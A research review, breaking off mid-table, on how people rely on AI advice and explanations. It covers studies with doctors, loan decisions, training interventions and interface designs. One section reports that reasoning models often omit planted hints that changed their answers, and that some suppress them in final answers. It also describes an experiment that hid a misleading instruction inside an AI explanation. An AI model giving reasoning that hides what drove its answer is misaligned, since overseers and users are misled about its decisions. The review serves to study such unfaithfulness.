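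A statement of doubt can also help if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, probably because knowing that a model is unsure doesn't reveal the right answer.

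### What the stated reasoning leaves out

All these readers were judging whether an answer was right. Whether the text reports what produced the answer is a separate matter, and researchers usually test it with a planted hint:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
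3. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The best-known result comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended little on model size.

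These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the main figures, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched the text for mentions of the hint and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
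| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is biggest for the professor hint. If a model writes that a professor favours option C and then argues for C on other grounds, it has mentioned the hint but not its effect on the answer. A reader of that trace would at least know that the hint was there.

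DeepSeek R1's score rose from 39% to 74.8% in the newer test, but this doesn't show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young attributes much of the rise to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. The newer test didn't include the closed models that many people use.

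Most users would see the hint acknowledged even less often than these rates suggest. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer might leave it out along with most of the other reasoning.

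Suppose a hint decides 300 of 1,000 answers, and a model acknowledges the hint in 70% of those 300 and in none of the other 700. That leaves 790 answers with no acknowledgement, and the hint decided 90 of them, or 11%. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acknowledgement rate of 25%, the hint would have decided 225 of 925 such answers, or 24%, so a missing acknowledgement would hardly lower a reader's estimate from the original 30%.

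Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasoning without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, and also when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each answer can come with a sensible explanation, so a user who asks only one of the questions has no reason to suspect a problem. The 2026 paper adds its own examples but doesn't estimate how common they are.

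*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, based on tests with small and medium-sized models, that a reasoning trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A hint might lead a model to consider an argument it had overlooked, and that argument might then decide the answer. The trace would be incomplete but not false. Developers can also train models to be more open about the hints they use. In the examples in *CRoS* (2026), a model trained with a new reward names hints that another model uses without mentioning, but both models still switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

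### A sound argument from an unsound model

Someone who checks every step of an argument learns whether its conclusion follows, which is all they need for a mathematical proof or a route through a maze.

A loan recommendation is different, because the reasons support it without proving it. Suppose a language model advises rejecting an applicant and writes that his repayments would take up 45% of his income and that he has missed two payments. The loan officer confirms both facts and agrees that they are good grounds for rejection. But if the model would have approved the same application from another postcode, the explanation leaves out the feature that decided the case. Reading it more carefully won't reveal the omission, because everything it states is true.

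A faithful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from practice.

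The officer could test the model directly by changing only the postcode and asking again. But she would have to suspect the postcode first, and a well-argued rejection gives her no reason to suspect it.

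## What expertise and training change

A loan officer who has seen lenders use postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity might suspect the postcode regardless of the model's explanation. Someone who has built credit models, who has used this one for years, or whose manager has warned her about it might do the same. People call all of these expertise, but they affect different parts of a judgement.

| What the officer has | What it could add | What could go wrong |
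|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of lending | A better explanation of her own to compare with the model's | She accepts errors that fit what her profession believes |
| Knowledge of machine learning | An understanding of what a chart measures and how models fail | She reads more into technical output than it contains |
| Practice with the tool | A sense of how often it is right | She becomes too confident if its mistakes rarely come to light |
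| Instruction in the tool's limits | A reason to check, and an idea of where | She distrusts sound answers along with faulty ones |

Most of the evidence comes from comparing existing groups, such as senior and junior doctors. Senior doctors know more medicine, but they may also be more confident and have more experience with software, so a difference between the groups doesn't show which of these caused it. Only a few experiments have assigned training at random.

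### Specialists who receive wrong advice

Many studies of domain experts come from medicine. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case history and advice on the diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Each participant received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

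The first two rows of this table follow from other figures in the paper.

| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the advice was right | 90% | 75% |
| Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 50% | 38% |
| Got both cases with wrong advice right | 28% | 17% |
| Got neither of them right | 28% | 42% |

Radiologists did better than the others whether the advice was right or wrong, but the gap between results with right and wrong advice was about as large for radiologists (40 points) as for the others (38). Nobody worked without advice, so the gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice.

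Gaube and colleagues also conclude that individual doctors differ widely, with some "susceptible" to wrong advice and others critical of it. Two cases of wrong advice per person are too few to show this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would resist both and 25% would resist neither, which is close to what happened.

Radiologists thought less of advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

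Experience made more difference in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

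| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly, suggestion right | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A hospital that tried out such a system mainly on cases the system gets right might conclude that it no longer needs its most experienced readers, who catch the most errors. Even those readers got fewer than half the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. Because the three groups had 27 people in total, the exact differences between them are uncertain.

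Software that helps less skilled people can also make skilled people perform worse. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* reports that the software raised the share of easier cancers that the 44 less skilled readers caught by 1.6 percentage points. On the 15 harder cancers, it lowered the share that the six best readers caught by 14.5 points. Perhaps the best readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that an area was healthy. The second result needs repeating, though, because it comes from only six people and the researchers used the same data to separate better readers from worse ones.

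Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly when they worked without the AI, so the tutors' advantage may have come from treating its suggestions more critically. The tutors had no clear advantage when the AI gave its reasoning in words alone, but they did when the reasoning came with highlighted text. This difference is hard to explain if the written reasons simply persuaded them.

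Medical studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI helps experts or non-experts more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, lists nine studies in which AI helped both groups about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. Experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful in four of the five studies that measured these opinions, but only five of the ten studies that measured clinicians' behavior found that experts followed the AI less often.

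### Clinicians who see the model's explanation

Gaube and colleagues varied the advice but not its explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a biased model. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 were assigned to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 were not. The participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

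The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from systematically biased models, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the drop.

These explanations should have been easy to fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Any of these clinicians would know that weak bones don't cause pneumonia, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the result. They may have hardly looked at the highlights, or not realised that a highlight on a bone meant the model was using the bone. They may also have assumed the tool was imprecise and that a highlight near the lungs was close enough. Domain knowledge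 would make the explanation look wrong only to someone who also understood what the highlight meant.

Explanations may add little for specialists even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and seeing the same scans again could also have helped.

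Less specialised doctors have more room to improve. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine benefited from correct advice that came with explanations. The 106 radiologists already diagnosed most cases accurately. Because the result concerns correct advice, it doesn't show whether explanations would have helped either group reject incorrect advice.

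### When the expert and the model make the same mistake

An expert who disagrees with a model has a reason to recheck her decision, but nothing prompts her to if both have made the same mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues, in *AI and XAI second opinion* (2024), call it false confirmation when an AI endorses a person's wrong decision.

How much false confirmation matters depends on whether the expert and the model tend to err on the same cases. Suppose that an expert is right 90% of the time and a model 80%, with two possible answers in each case. In 100 cases:

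| | Separate mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| They disagree | 26 | 14 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 97% | 91% |

If an expert and a model make unrelated mistakes, the expert can reasonably become much more confident when the model agrees with her. If the model was trained on decisions by people like her, it probably shares many of their mistakes, and its agreement should raise her confidence by only about one point. She can't tell from a single case which situation she is in, and an explanation that gives familiar reasons won't help her.

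Shared mistakes also limit what careful checking can achieve. In the second column, an expert who resolved all 14 disagreements correctly would still get eight cases wrong.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (2024), Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's advice on how urgently patients needed care more readily when it agreed with their own judgement. Some extra trust in such cases is reasonable, as the table shows.

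Health workers in Manila gave a similar account of software that looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays and marks them on a heatmap. In *Implementing computer-aided detection for TB active case finding*, staff said they felt more confident when the software's score, its heatmap and their own assessment agreed, particularly in difficult cases. When they and the software disagreed, they examined the patient more thoroughly. Mistakes that staff and the software both made in difficult cases would therefore get the least scrutiny. The evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show how often such mistakes occurred.

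### Practice and feedback

Practice might correct some of these biases if people find out when the model was wrong. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems* (2020), Nourani, King and Ragan varied whether people saw an image classifier's errors early or late. Early errors lowered domain experts' trust, and it stayed low. Experts who saw correct outputs before errors adjusted their trust as they learned how the system performed. Novices relied on the system too much because they couldn't recognise its errors.

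In that study, domain knowledge made practice useful because the experts could see from the images when the classifier was wrong. A loan officer doesn't get such quick feedback, so she may learn little about the model's errors from her first 100 applications. She may also go a long time without seeing its worst faults. If a fault affects one application in 200, there is a 61% chance that she won't see it in her first 100.

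Long experience can leave a person with a strong impression of a tool but little evidence about it. Data scientists with more years in machine learning did rate the charts in Kaur and colleagues' survey slightly lower, but they had probably learned over those years which of their models failed.

### What technical training adds

Knowledge of machine learning should help people understand what an explanation means. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier fieldwork in a company where business analysts read a model's accuracy score as simply good or bad, while data scientists wanted to know which kinds of error the model made.

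Ehsan and colleagues ran an experiment comparing people with and without an AI background. Participants watched three robots carry food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots took the same steps and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in words, another described in words what it was doing, and the third displayed numerical estimates of how useful each possible action would be. It always chose the action with the highest estimate.

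The numbers were faithful, since they determined what the robot did, but they didn't explain why one action was better than another. Both groups still trusted them too much, and people with an AI background were more inclined to do so. Lahaye (2024) quotes some of the participants' comments in a set of lecture slides, *Explainable AI*. One person without an AI background couldn't understand the numbers and therefore "deemed it to be intelligent". People with an AI background thought they could do "more with numbers" if the robot failed.

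The second reason is better than the first. Someone repairing the robot could use those values, but only with information the participants lacked, such as what the robot had learnt from. Technical training may have led people to value the kind of output they were used to working with, whether or not it answered the question at hand. The study measured impressions such as confidence and perceived intelligence, so we don't know whether either group would have followed a faulty robot.

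### Many people hardly read the explanation

Neither kind of knowledge can help people who don't read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came across this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked 283 people recruited online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final one. The AI was right about 11 of them. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

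In the second round of the study, which used the bar charts and texts, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Only 13% followed it. Some of the other 87% may have read the instruction and ignored it because it contradicted both the data and their task. The researchers also admit that they hid it too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer.

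Other results support the idea that people read selectively. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The quick decisions were no less accurate than the slow ones, probably because people slowed down for harder cases.

Spillner and colleagues also compared people who said they had experience with AI to people who said they had none. The table covers cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

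| | Experience with AI | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one | 47.1% | 51.0% |

People with experience were misled less often, but they also failed to follow good advice more often. The overall switching rates imply that the AI was right in about 64% of disagreements. If that rate applied to both groups, people with experience gave the right final answer in about 55% of disagreements and the others in 54%. Their caution would have helped them more with a less accurate AI and harmed them with one that was right in more than two thirds of disagreements.

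Text explanations produced a larger difference. People without experience switched 73.3% of the time when the AI was wrong and 76.7% when it was right, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. People with experience switched 36.9% and 51.1% of the time, respectively. With bar charts, however, experienced people switched to wrong answers more often (59.0%) than to right ones (53.0%).

The researchers did not test whether any of these rates differed between the groups, though their statistical model indicates that experience weakened the general influence of text explanations. A yes-or-no answer about experience also doesn't distinguish someone who has built models from someone who often uses a chatbot.

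### Training assigned at random

To learn what training does, researchers have to assign it at random. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) did this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* with 480 US crowd workers, who received one of five short tutorials or none. Participants then judged whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or invented by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple model could make these judgments with 86% accuracy, but participants had no help from it while judging.

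One tutorial listed rules drawn from research, for example that invented reviews contain more superlatives. Three others each showed ten example reviews, chosen in different ways, and highlighted the words that mattered most to the model. The fifth combined rules and examples. Every tutorial group did better than the group without training, but accuracy reached only about 60%. The improvement was statistically significant only for the groups given the rules alone or the randomly chosen examples.

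Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. About 90% of those who received both rules and examples called the tutorial useful, although their improvement could have been due to chance. They rated it significantly more useful than the group given random examples rated theirs, even though the evidence of improvement was strongest for random examples.

Interviews with 16 graduate students suggest why the tutorials did so little. The word "Chicago" was one of the model's signs of an invented review, because people imagining a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it. The tutorial examples highlighted the word without giving this reason. All 12 students who saw examples were confused about why certain words counted as signs of deception, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Seven simply memorised words or matched patterns.

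A second experiment gave another 480 people the combined tutorial and then varied how much help they had while judging. Highlights in two colours, one for signs of a genuine review and one for signs of an invented one, raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the model's prediction did not clearly raise it further. Because everyone had received the tutorial, the experiment can't show what the training contributed. Lai and colleagues note that the best results were no better than in their earlier work without such tutorials.

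In a third experiment, people performed better with tutorials and explanations from the simple model than with those from a deep-learning model, although the deep-learning model was more accurate (90.9%).

These experiments test whether people can learn a model's patterns, not whether they can learn its limits. The model happened to be right about all ten reviews in each set of examples, so nobody saw it make a mistake during training. In the second experiment, people would also have scored higher if they had accepted every prediction. Training meant to reduce overreliance would need examples in which the model is wrong for a reason people can learn to spot.

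In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) randomly assigned people to different tutorials on machine learning. The tutorials varied in how interactive they were and in whether they covered the model that people were about to use. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced overreliance, but only among people who were good at the task themselves. This may be because a tutorial can give people a reason to doubt the model, but they still have to find a better answer on their own.

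*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people played the part of a language model in training. They scored higher on a general AI literacy scale than the control group (55.2 against 51.4), with the largest gain on questions about data. The groups hardly differed on the question about recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them (5.53 against 5.42). Literacy scores can therefore rise without a similar rise in the skill people need to judge an AI's arguments.

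### Warnings that say where to look

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend teaching users what AI systems can and can't do, including that a language model's explanations may be unfaithful. They add that the performance figures developers usually report don't help much with this, because an everyday user can't tell what a score of 85% on a standard test means for their own task.

People also can't use an overall error rate to decide which answers to check. Suppose a loan model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and ten of those errors are among the 20 self-employed applicants. An officer who knows only the error rate and checks 20 applications at random will find four errors on average. If she has learnt that the model does badly with self-employed applicants, she can check those 20 and find ten.

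General warnings may just make people more doubtful of everything. When Adebayo and colleagues warned people about spurious cues, those who saw only a model's predictions lowered their opinion of the sound model but not of the faulty one.

### Trained physicians and a faulty chatbot

Longer courses might do more than a ten-minute tutorial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose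 to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Suggestions without inserted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors. If all the harm came from the three faulty cases, their reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

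The trial can't show whether the training worked, because every participant had received it. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, describes two groups that differed only in the advice they received. Untrained doctors might also have lost 28 points on the faulty cases, which would mean the course made no difference, or they might have lost 50, which would mean it helped a great deal. To find out, researchers would have to randomise both the course and the errors, so that trained and untrained doctors received both sound and faulty advice. Including sound advice would also show whether the course had merely made doctors more reluctant to accept any advice, as experience with AI may have done to the people in Spillner and colleagues' study.

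A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), also recruited only trained doctors. The 72 participants diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT tends to be and a signal of how far to trust it in each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the suggestions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so a prompt at the moment of decision improved the judgement even of doctors who were already trained.

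## Methods for reducing these errors

Several methods can change how people use advice and explanations, including the signals that helped trained doctors decide how far to trust ChatGPT. Some methods delay the first judgement, some make an explanation easier to check, and others get people to consider answers besides the one they expected. Any of them can reduce overreliance just by making people reject more advice and explanations, whether right or wrong.

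### Counting both kinds of error

The person in the earlier example accepted 76 of an AI's 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. One new interface might lead her to reject a fifth of the answers she would have accepted, whether right or wrong. Another might help her catch half of the 14 wrong answers but also lead her to reject two more right ones.

| | Before | Rejects a fifth of everything | Catches half the errors |
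|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts, AI right | 76 | 61 | 74 |
| Accepts, AI wrong | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 55% | 35% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 24% | 7.5% |
| Joint accuracy | 82% | 70% | 87% |

Both interfaces reduce overreliance, but the first makes her decisions much worse. With two possible answers, a method improves joint accuracy only if

fall in overreliance × AI's error rate > rise in underreliance × AI's accuracy

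For an AI that is right 80% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in underreliance cancels out a fall of four points in overreliance. In experiments where half the AI's answers are wrong, the two count equally, so a method that makes people more sceptical looks better than it would with a system that seldom errs. The forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested with an AI that was right three times out of four reduced overreliance but did not improve decisions across all the meals in the study.

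### Slowing the first judgement

A partial explanation gives only some of the AI's reasons, so users have to work out the rest before they can tell whether the answer is right. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two tests of partial explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one, or none.

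Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If extra work protects people, as the theory behind forcing functions holds, those who received only part of the explanation should have done best. The cost-benefit account fits better, since a complete route is easier to check than half of one. On tasks like these, designers have no reason to hold back part of a good explanation. The main result concerns only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people also rejected more correct ones.

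Forcing functions have also had little success in writing tasks. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about matters such as maternity leave and travel. For each question, they had a policy document and a language model's suggested reply, which they could copy, edit or ignore. Four of the suggested replies were hallucinations, plausible statements that the document did not support. Each person worked with one of three aids, which the researchers switched on for half the questions:

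- Formulate: write a reply before seeing the model's.
- Read First: read the document before seeing the rest of the task.
- Highlight: see the passages of the document that most resembled the model's reply marked in colour.

The researchers scored the replies for accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. Scores averaged 5.77 with sound suggestions and 4.34 with hallucinated ones, and the aids did not significantly reduce that difference. The researchers write in the paper's introduction that the aids improved quality overall, but that effect could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

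People rarely overrelied on the suggestions, so the aids had little to correct. The researchers judged that people used some of the suggested text in 92% of replies when it was sound and in 13% when it was hallucinated. The same four questions always came with hallucinations, so scores may have been lower with hallucinations partly because those questions were harder. The right reply to one of them was that the writer didn't know and the employee should ask a manager. The paper also classes 19 of the 34 people as never having used a sound suggestion. This contradicts the 92% figure, so the paper's comparisons between types of user are unreliable.

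Writing a reply first can fail, as some individual replies show. One person in the Formulate group wrote that they did not have the information, then saw a hallucinated reply and submitted a reworded version of it. In another task, someone copied the model's false statement that employees could use the corporate card for a personal hotel booking, and added the correct instruction to use a personal card. Unlike a yes-or-no decision, a written reply lets people include both their own answer and the AI's.

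People also disliked the extra work. One objected that it is "always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that this effort made people rely more on the model's text when they didn't have to write first. In those tasks, the Formulate group used the model's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the Highlight group, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). They recommend using forcing functions only when the AI is unsure, which would save time but wouldn't help when the AI is confident but wrong.

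*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test of three forcing functions in a more serious setting, in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The forcing functions did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Putting the evidence on the screen

A designer can give people something easier to check instead of making them think harder. In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people saw a claim, the AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, as a percentage. They could click two boxes on the same screen to open the documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's certainty, and the third had no explanation. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. The AI was right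 on four of the eight claims.

| | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to reliance, so the documents worked about as well without an explanation as with one. People given explanations were less likely to open all the documents, although they did not clearly accept more errors. Because everyone had the documents, the experiment could not measure how much they helped.

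The experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta is better evidence on that point, because only some participants received sources. The sources reduced both overreliance and underreliance, although people seldom opened the links. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Perhaps people check more when the evidence is one click away on the same page, or when they think of the task as fact-checking and so expect to read the evidence.

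When people have plenty of time, they may ignore the AI. In Warren and colleagues' pilot sessions, participants had no time limit for deciding whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents instead. The researchers wanted to study how people used the AI, so they changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim. If the main goal is right answers, though, ignoring the AI in favour of good evidence may not be a problem, apart from the time it takes.

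The evidence can mislead people too. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants then took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A system that selected documents to support its own verdict could mislead readers this way, and checking every quotation would not reveal the problem.

A loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will repay, but if the explanation mentions two missed payments, the system could show the payment record next to it. She could then check this in seconds and use the time saved to consider what the explanation leaves out.

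### Considering other answers

The matching heuristic and confirmation bias both depend on what people believe when they open an explanation. One remedy is for the officer to write down her decision and main reasons before she opens the explanation. She then can't persuade herself that she would have named missed payments anyway, or reinterpret the application to fit the chart.

Writing down an answer first can also make people reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, the least confident students adopted its answer 82% of the time, and the most confident 36%. More confident students were more likely to keep their own answers even after the researchers controlled for whether the AI was right. Answering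 first therefore protects people only to the extent that their confidence is justified. The students did not record their reasons, and it is unclear whether doing so would help or just make them more attached to their answers.

A more radical proposal is for the system to stop recommending an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023), Miller argues that forcing functions still explain only the machine's decision, even if they delay showing it. His alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. A loan officer might see six years in the same job listed as evidence that an applicant will repay and two missed payments listed as evidence against it, along with a similar list for default.

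Without a recommendation, the person has nothing to accept or reject, so overreliance and underreliance no longer apply. The relevant comparison is between the person's accuracy and the AI's. If the officer would be right 75% of the time with the lists and the AI 80%, using the new screen would make decisions five percentage points less accurate than following the AI, however carefully she thought. The new screen would also take longer to read.

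Warren and colleagues still described evaluative AI as theoretical in 2026, but two experiments tested something similar. When Palod and colleagues gave people reasons for and against a model's answer, people accepted somewhat more correct answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones, but both changes could be due to chance. Explaining every option separately does little for people who can't judge the explanations. In HIVE, GradCAM maps for each of four possible labels hardly helped people pick the right bird when the model was wrong.

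Other methods change the information that comes with the output:

- Ha and Kim (2024), in *Improving Trust in AI with Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, compared four debiasing conditions and three types of explanation. Giving users information beforehand reduced their bias. Text explanations produced more trust than visual ones, which is a benefit only if the system deserves it.
- Counterfactual explanations state what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, report that in clinical decisions these can reduce reliance on wrong outputs but take more mental effort.
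- A system can describe a case without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, from 2022, tested this on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, people made the same unbiased decisions as they did without it.

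The flags worked because people's own decisions were fair. If people had been biased and the AI fair, a method that leaves their decisions unchanged might have preserved their bias.

### Comparing the tool with a control

None of these methods helps much if the explanation tool itself is faulty. Before trusting a tool, analysts could first check its output for an untrained model and for a model with a known fault, as the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues suggest.

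For a loan model, the analyst could shuffle the repayment outcomes among the borrowers, train a copy of the model on the shuffled data and look at its SHAP charts. The charts will still have long and short bars, but the pattern will reflect only chance. If she starts explaining why the bars make sense, she has learnt that she can read meaning into a chance pattern. If the charts look much the same as the real model's, she has reason to doubt the tool or the model.

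The analyst also needs one copy of the model with a planted fault and one without. The plain-gradient maps of tagged dog photographs highlighted the tag for both models, so an analyst who saw only the faulty model's maps would wrongly conclude that the tool could reveal the fault.

Showing analysts control charts before an audit is a proposed procedure. The evidence for it comes from tests of explanation tools, which don't show whether analysts find more faults after seeing the charts. A trial could give the charts to half the analysts before an audit, then count the faults each group finds and the sound models each group rejects.

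The second count matters because a bad first impression can last, as it did for the domain experts who saw an image classifier's errors early. An analyst who has just seen a tool produce convincing but meaningless charts might ignore it even where it works. The routine also requires training extra models, which takes little time for a table of loan applications but could be impractical for a large language model.

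### Different tasks, different support

The study by Cohen and colleagues suggests that no single form of support works everywhere. In the visual puzzles, students had to infer a missing panel in a pattern. After answering alone, they saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap, and could change their own answer after each.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
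|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanations made the students more confident but no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was exactly the same before and after the explanation. However, the study had no comparison group that looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from extra time to think.

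In two further studies, the researchers gave each group of 20 students different support. One study used 100 students and more visual puzzles, and the other used 80 students and logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on six of every ten questions. Each question had more than two possible answers, so students could reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. The researchers therefore counted how often students found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

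| | Agreed when AI right | Found the right answer when AI wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
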